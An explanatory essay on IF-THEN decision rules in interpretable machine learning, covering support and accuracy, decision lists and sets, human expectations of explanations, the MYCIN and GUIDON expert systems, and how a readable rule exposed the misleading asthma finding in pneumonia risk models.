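# IF-THEN rules as explanations: what makes them readable and where they fail

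## What decision rules are and what a good explanation does

A decision rule has an IF-part with one or more conditions and a THEN-part with a prediction. For example, "IF a house is big AND its location is good, THEN its value is high." People can write such rules by hand. In machine learning, an algorithm finds them in data on past cases, such as houses whose values are known. A collection of rules can form a complete model that makes a prediction for a new case from its recorded features.

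Rules have a reputation for being easy to understand. Christoph Molnar, in the chapter *Decision Rules* of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)* (2025), calls them "probably the most interpretable prediction models". Interpretable means, roughly, that a person can understand why the model gave its prediction. The reputation makes most sense when rules are compared with other models. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, describes a model made of 200 small decision trees. Every prediction combines the output of all 200, and a single measurement from a heart examination might appear in 30 of the trees with 15 different cut-offs. A doctor who wants to know why such a model flagged a patient has no single statement to read. A rule provides one, though it may not explain the prediction to the doctor.

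### One rule, taken apart

In the rule

`IF size = big AND location = good THEN value = high`

size and location are features, the recorded facts about a house. "Size = big" is one condition and "location = good" is another. The AND means that both must be true before the rule applies. Rule length is the number of conditions, here two. The THEN-part predicts one of three classes of value: low, ok or high.

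Two numbers usually accompany a rule. Support, or coverage, is the share of all cases that satisfy the IF-part. In Molnar's example, 100 of 1,000 houses are big and in a good location, so the support is 10%. Accuracy, or confidence, is the share of those covered cases for which the prediction is right. Of the 100 houses, 85 have a high value, as the rule predicts, so the accuracy is 85%. Because support doesn't depend on the THEN-part and accuracy is calculated only from the covered houses, neither number shows how many high-value houses the rule misses. An accuracy of 85% is also impressive only if far fewer than 85% of all houses have a high value.

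Adding a condition to a rule can never raise its support. Every house that satisfies "location = good AND size = big" also satisfies "location = good", so the extra condition either removes houses from the covered group or leaves it unchanged. Accuracy can rise or fall, depending on which houses drop out. The table of ten invented houses in Molnar's chapter is enough to show both effects. It includes whether the owners allow pets. All four rules below predict a high value.

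| IF-part | Houses covered | Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| location = good | 5 | 50% | 60% |
| location = good AND size = big | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| location = good AND size = small | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| location = good AND pets = only cats | 2 | 20% | 0% |

A learning algorithm that selects rules by accuracy will pick the second row, which is why longer rules tend to be more accurate on the data they were learned from. But the 100% accuracy is based on two houses. With enough conditions, a rule can fit a single house perfectly and give no reason to expect that it will hold for the next one, a problem called overfitting.

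Both big houses in the data are in good locations, so "IF size = big THEN value = high" covers the same two houses with the same accuracy. The location condition is therefore unnecessary here, although a reader would naturally take it as part of the reason.

### Several rules together

One rule with 10% support leaves 90% of the houses without a prediction. Molnar estimates that a good classifier for house values might need 10 or 20 rules. With that many rules, two with different predictions may apply to the same house, or none may apply.

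A decision list solves the first problem with a fixed order. The user starts at the top, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. For the second problem there is the default rule, which has no conditions and covers whatever is left. Its prediction is often the most common class among the cases that no other rule covers. For the ten houses, a list could look like this:

```
IF size = big AND location = good THEN value = high
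ELSE IF location = good THEN value = ok
ELSE value = low
```

The first rule covers two houses and is correct for both. The second covers three more and is correct for two of them. The default rule covers the remaining five and is correct for three, so the full list is correct for seven of the ten houses.

The second rule, "IF location = good THEN value = ok", is a poor rule by itself because two of the five houses in good locations have an ok value and three have a high one. It does better inside the list because the first rule has already removed the big houses, so it applies only to houses that are in a good location and not big. Krishnamoorthy points out that the meaning of each rule in a list depends on all the preceding rules having failed. This is easy to keep in mind with three rules, but to understand the fifteenth rule, a reader has to remember fourteen failed IF-parts.

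The rules in a decision set have no order. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) write the two forms side by side in *No silver bullet*, and the visible difference is that a list has ELSE IF where a set has IF. One way to avoid conflicts in a set is to make the rules mutually exclusive. In the house example, that means adding the hidden condition to the second rule, which becomes "IF location = good AND size is not big". The rule is longer, but a person can now read it on its own. If the rules overlap, the set needs a way to resolve conflicts, such as a majority vote, possibly with more weight for the more accurate rules. Like a list, a set can leave cases uncovered, so it usually has a default rule too.

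Conflicts are common. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, use the term negative overlap for when two rules with different predictions can apply to the same case. They used a logic solver to check, for every pair of rules with different predictions, whether any possible case satisfies both IF-parts. About half of these pairs overlapped in the rule sets learned with Orange, a data mining toolkit, and 99% did in those from Boomer, a tool that adds up the contributions of many rules. Overlap is less of a problem for Boomer than the figure suggests, because the method gets its accuracy from combining overlapping rules. The test also counts overlaps that no real case ever falls into. Still, a user of either tool cannot assume that a single rule explains a prediction. In some models, as Krishnamoorthy notes, 10 to 20 rules apply at once,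 some raising the prediction and others lowering it. Their joint effect can be hard to trace even if each rule is readable.

### The case for rules, and its limits

The usual argument for IF-THEN rules starts with their resemblance to ordinary speech and, according to Molnar, to the way people think. A person can check a rule by hand, since each condition is either true or false for a given case. Rule models also tend to leave out irrelevant features, whereas a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, by default gives every feature a weight. Using few features is one form of sparsity, along with having few rules and short rules.

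Rules also provide both global and local explanations, which other methods often supply separately. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) point out in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that the whole set of rules describes the model, while the rule that applies to a particular case can explain that prediction.

Molnar praises rules only when their features are intelligible, their IF-parts are short ("maximum 3, I would say"), the rules are few, and they form either a list or a set without overlap. The limit of three is a judgement from experience, and Molnar gives no number for "few". Rules also describe smooth relations badly because their predictions change only in steps.

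Researchers who build rule learners mostly define interpretability by the parts of it they can count. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) notes that many recent works define it as smaller or fewer rules, and mentions one whose definition also includes minimal overlap. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) measures the complexity of a rule set by the total length of its rules. By that measure, the house list above scores three. Five rules with two conditions each score ten, and so do two rules with five conditions each, although only the two-condition rules stay within Molnar's limit. Counting conditions also doesn't show whether the features are intelligible, since a very short rule may use an index that no reader can decode.

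### What people expect of an explanation

An explanation here means an answer to a why-question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications to find out what people consider a good explanation, and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about this. His main findings include that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Molnar's summary of the review, *Human-friendly Explanations*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, also lists truthfulness and generality, which Miller includes among the things people consider when judging an explanation.

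Contrastive means that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the outcome that occurred the fact and the one the asker had in mind the foil. Suppose the list above predicts a high value for a big house in a good location, and the owner had expected "ok". The answer is "because it is big", since a smaller house in the same place would get "ok". If the owner had expected "low", the answer is "because the location is good", since a big house in a bad location falls through to the default rule. The same two-condition rule therefore gives two different explanations, and which one the owner wants depends on what they expected.

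Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define this precisely. The answer to a WHY question is a set of features that guarantees the prediction as long as their values stay the same, whatever happens to the other features. The answer to a WHY NOT question is a set of features whose change could lead to a different prediction. Neither set includes any unnecessary features. For the big house in the good location, the WHY answer is size and location together, and there are two WHY NOT answers, size alone and location alone.

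Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people also ask about plain facts, typically because they are curious how something fits into the world, and that such a question calls for an unbroken causal chain. A rule with two conditions would explain little to someone who wonders how house values in a town come about.

Explanations are selective because the full list of causes is nearly always too long to give. Miller cites a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident whose causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People pick out one or two causes and favour abnormal ones. Faulty seals explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than the oxygen in the atmosphere does, though the explosion needed both. Molnar gives the example of an expensive house with two balconies. Its size, its neighbourhood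 and a recent renovation may each have contributed as much to the predicted price as the second balcony, but the second balcony may still be the best explanation because it is unusual.

A short rule is selective too, but the algorithm chooses its conditions because they predict well over many houses. Some algorithms discard any condition below a minimum support, so a second balcony may never enter the model if few houses have one.

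Explanation is social, because it is part of a conversation and should suit the person asking. Miller applies the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims to it, which are to say what you have grounds to believe, say as much as the other person needs, stay relevant, and be clear. In one experiment Miller describes, participants had to explain why a boy named George had assaulted someone in a school fight. They changed their explanation to give a cause they thought the listener didn't already know. With houses, an estate agent who knows the street only needs to hear that the house is big, while a buyer from another city may first want to know what makes the location good. The printed rule is the same for both, so a person or other software has to adapt the explanation to each of them.

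A truthful explanation has to hold for the model and for other cases. Molnar writes that if a second balcony explains a higher price for one house, it should also go with a higher price for other houses, or at least similar ones. Rules have an advantage in being true to the model, since the rule is the model itself and not a description fitted to it afterwards. But the rule that applied is not always a correct explanation by itself. For a small house in a good location, the list above uses the rule "IF location = good THEN value = ok". A good location alone does not guarantee that prediction, because a big house there would get "high". A correct explanation has to include the size, which the rule does not mention.

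For decision sets, Siala and colleagues proved when a rule can safely be used as the explanation of its own prediction. If no rule with a different prediction overlaps with it, its conditions are sufficient for the prediction. If, in addition, no rules with different predictions overlap anywhere in the set and the rule has no redundant condition, the explanation contains nothing superfluous. One of their examples of redundancy is a rule that requires a salary above zero and an age above 10, in a population where only people of 18 or over have a salary. The age condition is true whenever the salary condition is, so a reader might waste time thinking about it. Finding an explanation without superfluous parts is harder for decision lists. The problem is NP-hard, so in general a person can't solve it by hand, although Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that software can solve it efficiently in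 practice.

A rule can correctly explain a prediction that is wrong. For 15 of the 100 big houses in good locations, the house rule correctly explains why the model predicted a high value, but the value is not high. A regularity also differs from a cause. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got only 50% in an exam and is told that most students scored around 50%. This may be true, but it will not satisfy the student, who wants to know what caused the mark. "Of the big houses in good locations, 85% have a high value" also describes only a regularity. The conditions cause the model's prediction, but support and accuracy cannot show whether they cause the house's value.

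Finally, people prefer general explanations, meaning ones that cover many cases. Molnar's example of a very general explanation is "The house is expensive because it is big." Support is the obvious way to measure generality. Experiments back up this preference. In one that Miller describes, a woman has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea, and participants preferred the single explanation that she is pregnant to three separate causes, one for each symptom. In a rule, there is a trade-off between generality and accuracy. In the ten-house example, location alone covers five houses with 60% accuracy, while location and size together cover two with 100% accuracy. Generality also conflicts with the preference for abnormal causes, which are rare by definition. Molnar thinks people prefer an abnormal cause when there is one and are otherwise content with a general one.

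The criteria can also conflict in other ways. An explanation that names two causes out of thirty leaves out most of the truth, but people seem to prefer it to a long list. Molnar finds this disturbing and exempts some situations from the criteria altogether. Someone who has to debug a model, or who is legally required to state every factor in a decision, needs the complete list of causes.

### Using a rule, believing it and accepting it

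People also mean different things when they call a model interpretable, and Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three of these meanings. The first is comprehensibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. One can measure this by giving people the rules and some new houses and counting their errors.

The second is agreement with prior knowledge, or justifiability. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the user's knowledge. A model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is very easy to understand, but nobody who knows about weather would believe it. Molnar imagines a subtler violation, in which a larger size lowers the predicted price of a few houses. The model may have learned this because it improves the predictions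 through some complicated interaction between features, but it contradicts the common belief that larger houses cost more. One can force the model to respect this belief, but that may make it less accurate.

The third sense is plausibility, which is how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues treat each sense as a precondition for the next, because people have to understand a rule before they can compare it with what they know, and they are unlikely to accept it if it conflicts with that knowledge. But a rule can satisfy the first two senses without being plausible. For example, the rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but it may not satisfy anyone as an explanation of the weather.

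The best illustration from Fürnkranz and colleagues uses learned rules about the quality of living in cities. Users gave high ratings to a rule that predicts a high quality of living for cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to one that predicts the same for cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. Anybody can apply either rule, and both fit with what people know about cities, since a place with a music industry and many companies is probably doing well. But hardly anyone would say a city is pleasant to live in because of the number of records made there. The three well-rated rules in the example have one condition each and the three badly rated ones have two, so content, length or both could explain the difference in ratings. When Fürnkranz and colleagues tested length directly, in a series of five crowdsourcing experiments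 with 390 participants in total, they found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules.

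## MYCIN: rules that could be read but not justified

In the 1970s, the builders of MYCIN also found that people could apply a rule without accepting it as an explanation, though MYCIN's rules came from physicians and not from data. MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, suggesting which organisms might be causing an illness and which drugs to give. It was one of the first expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from specialists. William Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that its designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, thought users would accept the program only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice.

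### What WHY and HOW printed

MYCIN's rules formed chains, in which the THEN-part of one rule could settle a condition of another. To identify an organism, the program looked up the rules with conclusions about organisms and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unsettled, settling it became a new goal, and the program looked for rules that could do so. When the rules couldn't settle it, the program asked the doctor.

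Three of the rules concerned meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In shortened form, they were:

```
Rule 343: IF compromised host = no THEN immunosuppressed = no (1.0)
Rule 395: IF immunosuppressed = no THEN receiving steroids = no (1.0)
Rule 543: IF infection = meningitis AND evidence = only circumstantial
          AND type = bacterial AND receiving steroids = yes
          THEN organism = E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2)
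               or Pseudomonas (0.1)
```

A compromised host is a patient with weakened defences against infection. The numbers are certainty factors, which range from −1 to 1, where 1 means definite. They are not quite probabilities. Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the factors in causal rules also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

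In one consultation, question 23 was whether the patient, J. Smith, was a compromised host. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed rule 343 and its goal, to find out whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced rule 395 and the goal of finding out about steroids. A third produced rule 543 and the goal of identifying the organism, with a note that the first three conditions were already established. The doctor then answered no to question 23. MYCIN concluded from rules 343 and 395 that the patient was not receiving steroids, so it did not need a separate question about them.

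HOW went the other way, from a conclusion back to its grounds. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a consultation in which the doctor asks how MYCIN established the result of a gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups. MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led to it and printing what had stopped them. When the doctor later asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids, it printed that the fourth condition of rule 543 was already known to be false.

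These answers were truthful about the program because they came from a record of the rules it had used. Every rule consisted of parts from a library of about 60, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into a readable sentence. But WHY had only one meaning, roughly "how is this information useful?" A second WHY moved up to the next goal instead of giving the reason behind the first answer, which is what people usually want from a second "why" in conversation. Repeating WHY would never tell the doctor that steroids make *E. coli* more likely because they weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Rule 395 even has MYCIN infer cause from effect, since it concludes that steroids are absent when their effect is absent.

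### The tetracycline rule

Clancey joined the project in 1975 and set out to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The resulting program, GUIDON, was working by early 1979. It gave a student a case from MYCIN's library, let the student ask for data and propose organisms, and compared the student's choices with MYCIN's. The printed rules helped students surprisingly little, although the project had looked like a matter of engineering because MYCIN could already print its reasoning.

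One rule had puzzled Clancey from the start:

`IF age < 8 THEN do not prescribe tetracycline`

MYCIN's rule bars tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children below a certain age (7 in Clancey's later accounts). It has one condition, on a feature anybody understands, so it could hardly do better by the usual measures of interpretability. Yet Clancey recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he "knew what all the words meant" but not why the rule was correct. The rule omits the biological steps and the social judgement that justify it. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth through a chemical process called chelation, which discolours the permanent teeth. Doctors avoid it because people don't want discoloured teeth.

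The omission matters when a case is unusual. Suppose tetracycline is the only available drug for a child with a life-threatening infection. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can deliberately break it, accepting stained teeth to save the child's life. A doctor who has only the rule can't tell whether the drug would itself kill a young child. Clancey also describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally had to visit the San Joaquin Valley to be exposed to the organism, but unusual winds had carried it to them. MYCIN's rules could not diagnose these cases, but a person who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of them.

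When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively, so the experts hadn't simply forgotten to write the reasons down. The steps that lead from a patient's young age to the decision against tetracycline are the same every time, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. Rewriting the rules as causal steps wouldn't have helped much, because many of the steps can't be observed, and doctors often infer how bacteria entered the body only after they have the diagnosis. Clancey thought the short associations in the rules were an efficient way to reach a diagnosis, and MYCIN performed well in formal evaluations.

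Explanations also have no natural stopping point. The tetracycline chain soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey guessed that most people stop asking at stained teeth, because they already understand why one avoids a drug with unpleasant effects on the body. An explanation can satisfy people without being true. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited this explanation, but it remains a good memory aid.

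### What would justify a rule

Clancey found four kinds of justification among MYCIN's rules.

| Kind | Example | Why the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) | The class of organisms has these properties |
| Cause | Steroids point to *E. coli* in bacterial meningitis | A process in the body connects the two |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
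| Domain fact | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not given adequately | The medical definition of "adequately" |

Naming the property, fact or definition is usually enough to justify three of the four kinds of rule. Causal rules need more, and they range from those based on a mere correlation to those based on a well-understood mechanism. Most of MYCIN's causal rules were in between, with a known direction of cause but no full account of the process. Rules of all four kinds looked alike, so a reader could not tell a definition from a correlation. The reader could at least ask the physicians who had written them. That is impossible with rules learned from data, which can be seriously misleading about causes.

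Clancey called this kind of justification support. The rules also lacked structure, which is how the things in a rule are classified, and strategy, which is the plan that determines when to consider the rule. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) used the three terms to sort physicians' answers. A physician who explains the tetracycline rule by talking about chelation is giving support. One who says the child's age is just one of the contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) to consider is describing structure. One who explains when in a case to check contraindications is describing strategy.

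MYCIN had so little explicit structure that its knowledge base did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Without that structure, a rule could not be explained by generalising it. Another of its rules linked a low white blood cell count to *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. A low count is a form of weakened immunity, which lets bacteria already in the body cause an infection. That explains both this rule and the steroids rule. An explanation like this helps because one idea covers many rules, which is a different kind of generality from support, the measure of how many patients a learned rule covers.

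Structure can also make a numerical rule easier to grasp. Rule 500 divided the protein level in the spinal fluid into five bands and gave certainty factors for three or four types of meningitis in each. Clancey calls the rule formidable to look at, but the expert's summary was short: below 40, think of viral infections, and above 100, think of bacterial, fungal or tuberculous ones. The bands also made the certainty factors jump. A protein level just below 41 counted as evidence against bacterial meningitis (0.5), while a level of 41 counted as weak evidence for it (0.1). A reader would not learn from the table or the jump that infection stimulates protein production, which is the principle behind the rule.

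### Order as hidden knowledge and as accident

In logic, the order of conditions joined by AND makes no difference. In MYCIN it did, because the program worked through the conditions from first to last and might ask a question about each. Rule 535 shows why the authors cared about this:

```
Rule 535: IF infection = meningitis AND evidence = only circumstantial
          AND type = bacterial AND age > 17 AND alcoholic = yes
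          THEN organism = Diplococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

The condition that the patient is over 17 keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and it only works if it comes before the condition about alcohol. Being over 17 isn't evidence for *Diplococcus*. The first three conditions set the context, and their order makes the program decide whether the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. Only alcoholism explains the conclusion, but all five conditions have the same format.

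Clancey wrote a program to explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program first removed the conditions that only set the context or prevented pointless questions. This left the vast majority of the rules with one condition, so the length of a MYCIN rule was a poor guide to how many reasons it contained.

GUIDON once made an error because the rules' conditions were not labelled. A student suggested *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. But MYCIN had a rule linking ages between 15 and 55 to that organism, and Clancey considered the student's answer reasonable. The rule had not yet applied because some of its other conditions were still unknown. GUIDON could not tell that age was the evidence in this rule, whereas the age condition in rule 535 only prevented a silly question.

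Unlike the order of the conditions, the order of the rules had no reason behind it that the authors could have written down. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and each rule's number depended on when it was entered. Clancey calls this order "completely arbitrary". In one consultation, the program asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two illnesses of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both concerned *Diplococcus*, but three questions about other organisms came between them.

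A doctor might wonder why MYCIN asked about alcohol before the spleen. People usually ask contrastive questions like this. The only true answer was that the alcoholism rule had a lower number. The WHY command would print that rule, which explains why the question was relevant but not why it came first. Because MYCIN tried all the rules for a goal, their order mostly affected the conversation and not the diagnosis, but in a learned decision list the order helps determine the prediction.

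Clancey and Letsinger reorganised the rules in *NEOMYCIN* to make the strategy explicit. They separated the medical knowledge from general instructions, which they called meta-rules. One meta-rule, to pursue unusual causes if there are any, mentioned no disease. The program could then answer WHY by naming the step of the diagnosis it was working on, such as testing whether the patient had meningitis. The reorganisation took many hours with the original rule writers, who had to help work out what the conditions in their own rules were for. NEOMYCIN concentrated on strategy and structure rather than support, which Clancey described as a "bottomless pit". The program also did not contain the reasons for the order of some meta-rules.

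### The same answer for everyone

A good explanation also depends on who is asking. Clancey points out in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that MYCIN had no model of its user, so it never adapted an explanation to anyone's competence or interests. A first-year student and a specialist in infectious diseases who typed WHY at question 23 would both get rule 343. Users could stop after one WHY or continue up the chain, but this left the work to the person who knew least. A student would have needed to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover all the reasoning the program had considered.

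GUIDON did better here. It estimated which of MYCIN's rules a student had used, taking into account the student's training, the difficulty of each rule and earlier answers. It could then ask about a rule the student seemed to have missed. It also singled out the main evidence in a rule. For example, Rule 578 linked serious burns to *Pseudomonas* and had three other conditions that only set the context. When a student correctly suggested *Pseudomonas*, GUIDON gave the burn as the good reason to suspect it and mentioned the shared context separately.

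The project also began to add support, such as an expert's note on rule 578 explaining that the surface of a severe burn is sterile for a short time, after which bacteria colonise it and invade the tissue below within about five days. With this note, a student can understand why a burn matters. Clancey illustrates GUIDON with sample dialogues that show what such a tutor could do, but he doesn't measure what students learned from it. The reply about the 34-year-old patient also shows that GUIDON could adapt to a student only as far as the student reasoned like MYCIN.

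### Transparent to whom?

By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt the whole idea of transferring knowledge from experts to a program and then to students. The earlier work had treated a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. Clancey now preferred to call it a design rationale, which should include the shortcomings of the previous version and how people had used that version. Different circumstances could call for different justifications of the same rule.

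Drawing on Etienne Wenger's work, Clancey wrote that "glass box design" is a relation between a design and a community's practices, not a property of the system. On this view, the tetracycline rule can be transparent to doctors who learned about stained teeth in their training and opaque to a computer scientist who reads the same words. Adding more text to the rule would help, but students would also need to know where the knowledge came from, what it glosses over and how experts settle disagreements about it. In hindsight, and without testing the idea, Clancey suggested that GUIDON should have been preceded by a different exercise, in which students bring new cases from the clinic, try to defeat MYCIN and explain why it fails.

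In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, that people understand rules better when they help to write them. They gave 43 people from a university three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The AI's rules formed a decision tree, in which each path of yes-or-no tests is one rule. One group could only read the tree. A second could edit it, which changed the model. A third used CoExplain, a system that let them both edit the tree and ask the AI to improve the cut-offs or rearrange the tests. Participants then predicted the model's decisions, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

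For house prices, the rules hardly helped people who could only read them, who predicted 61.6% of the decisions correctly without the rules and 61.9% with them. Those who edited the rules by hand went from 82.5% to 89.6%, and those who edited them with the AI went from 80.6% to 87.6%. One reader complained that more bedrooms led to a low price in part of the tree, when logically they should raise it. But the study's design partly explains the difference between editors and readers, because the editors were predicting a model that followed rules they had written or approved, while the readers were given someone else's. The experimenters had also deliberately trained the original AI on different data from the data behind the background rules they gave participants.

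With that caveat, the result fits the experience with MYCIN, whose rules were hard to modify for people who hadn't written them. Someone who writes a rule has a reason for it, which a reader doesn't get from the printed conditions. Having a reason doesn't make the rule right, though. On data like those the AI originally learned from, models edited by hand were correct 59.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for unedited models and 69.9% for those edited jointly.

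Joint editing also took less than half as long as editing by hand, but as with MYCIN's rules, the AI's changes came without a medical or economic reason. The AI chose them to fit the data and stay close to the user's rules, and participants accepted about 90% of them. One participant, whose preferred condition on age kept disappearing, decided to "just follow the AI and see". Another realized that age was not a strong factor and thought the change made sense. Both learned something about how the model worked, but not why age should matter so little. The participants were mostly students working alone for an hour, so the study doesn't show whether a hospital department that maintained its rules together would come to understand them in the way Clancey had in mind.

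## Pneumonia risk: how a readable rule exposed a dangerous error

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh used an algorithm to find rules about pneumonia in hospital records. Unlike MYCIN's rules, these had no author who could explain them. One rule predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die. This was true in the records, but patients could have died if a hospital had acted on the rule.

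### Choosing patients for treatment at home

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for identifying pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which is cheaper than hospital care and usually more comfortable. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts narrowed more than 250 facts about each patient to 46, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. Each method learned from 9,847 of the patients and then predicted which of the other 4,352 would survive. About 11% of them died.

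The methods were logistic regression (a linear model that gives a probability), a neural network, a method that looks up the most similar past patients, a simple Bayesian model, two methods that search for dependencies between features, a tree with probabilistic branches, and a rule learner.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One of their sample rules is "IF age < 23 AND blood oxygen > 47.5 THEN low risk". The rules formed a decision set that used a weighted vote to settle conflicts and a default rule that predicted high risk.

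Accuracy was a poor guide for choosing a rule set. The rule set with the highest accuracy, 89.9%, put 98.9% of the test patients in the low-risk group, including 422 of the 451 who died. Ambrosino and colleagues then set the program to weight a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. Accuracy fell to 44.6%, but the low-risk group shrank to 1,521 patients, of whom 15 died. That death rate, about 1%, was the level the project's clinicians had asked for.

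Cooper and colleagues therefore compared the death rates among the patients each model expected to survive. When the models selected about 30% of patients, all eight death rates were below 1.5%. When they selected anywhere from 10% to 60%, no two models' death rates differed by more than one percentage point. Most of the differences from logistic regression were so small that detecting them reliably would have taken tens of thousands of patients or more.

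The rule models were also large, with between 90 and 427 rules and an average of 204 rules and 475 conditions. A typical rule was therefore within Molnar's limit of three conditions, but nobody could follow a vote among 204 rules by hand. A logistic regression with nine features and ten numbers performed about as well.

### The asthma rule

Neither of these two papers mentions the asthma rule. The story comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, whose first author had also worked on the 1997 study. In words, the rule was:

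`IF the patient has asthma THEN the risk of dying is lower`

Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. They don't report the rule's support or accuracy, or how many asthma patients went to intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which uses the same data, offers earlier and more intensive care only as a possible reason for the lower risk. This reason is believable, since asthma is a disease of the airways and one would expect it to make pneumonia worse.

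The error was dangerous because a hospital that used the predictions to send low-risk patients home would have sent home people with asthma, who were at low risk only because the hospital treated them so intensively. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home, but this assumption fails for patients with asthma. They needed it because their records contained no patients treated at home. They also ruled out randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, since some severely ill people would have ended up at home.

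Testing the models on more hospital patients would not have revealed the problem. The test patients showed the same asthma pattern, so a model that used it would, if anything, have scored slightly better than one that ignored it.

### True of the model, true of the data, wrong about home

Treatment can reverse an association. In an invented example, hospitals send nearly all pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, but only a tenth of the others.

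| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) |
| No asthma | 40 of 1,000 died (4%) | 1,080 of 9,000 died (12%) | 1,120 of 10,000 died (11.2%) |

Within each kind of care, patients with asthma die more often. Over all patients they die less often, because most of them get the better care. (The example ignores the fact that hospitals normally send their sickest patients to intensive care, which would raise the death rates in that column.)

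A rule learner given only the last column will find "IF asthma = yes THEN the patient survives". The rule has a support of 9% and an accuracy of 93.5%, compared with a survival rate of 88.8% among patients without asthma. Reading the rule set shows whether the rule describes the model. If the rules in the set vote, this one is only one contribution to a prediction, but it is still part of the model. Counting deaths confirms that the rule describes the data.

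It is harder to say whether the rule describes causes. In a sense, asthma did lower the death rate in this example, because it got people into intensive care. But a hospital needs to know what would happen to the same people without that care, and the last column doesn't show that. If all 1,000 patients with asthma were sent home, and home were no better than the ordinary ward, about 200 of them would die instead of 65.

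One remedy is to add treatment as a feature and retrain the model. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), the retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This amounts to comparing patients within a column of the table. But the patient hasn't been treated when the decision is made, so a doctor would have to enter the care being considered, and the pneumonia records had no column for "home".

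### What readability contributed

Because the rule was a single readable statement, people who knew some medicine could see that something was wrong with it and delete it. Caruana and colleagues also inferred from the rule that the neural networks, which were harder to inspect, had certainly learned the same asthma pattern. They report no test of this inference, but it was reasonable, since the logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk.

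Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the neural network's asthma error, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthma patients. But the project's researchers rejected the network because they also worried about similar errors that nobody had found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care and therefore look safe to send home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, where anyone could change the asthma weight from negative to zero or positive.

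The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the data. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a large gap. On the dataset with 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

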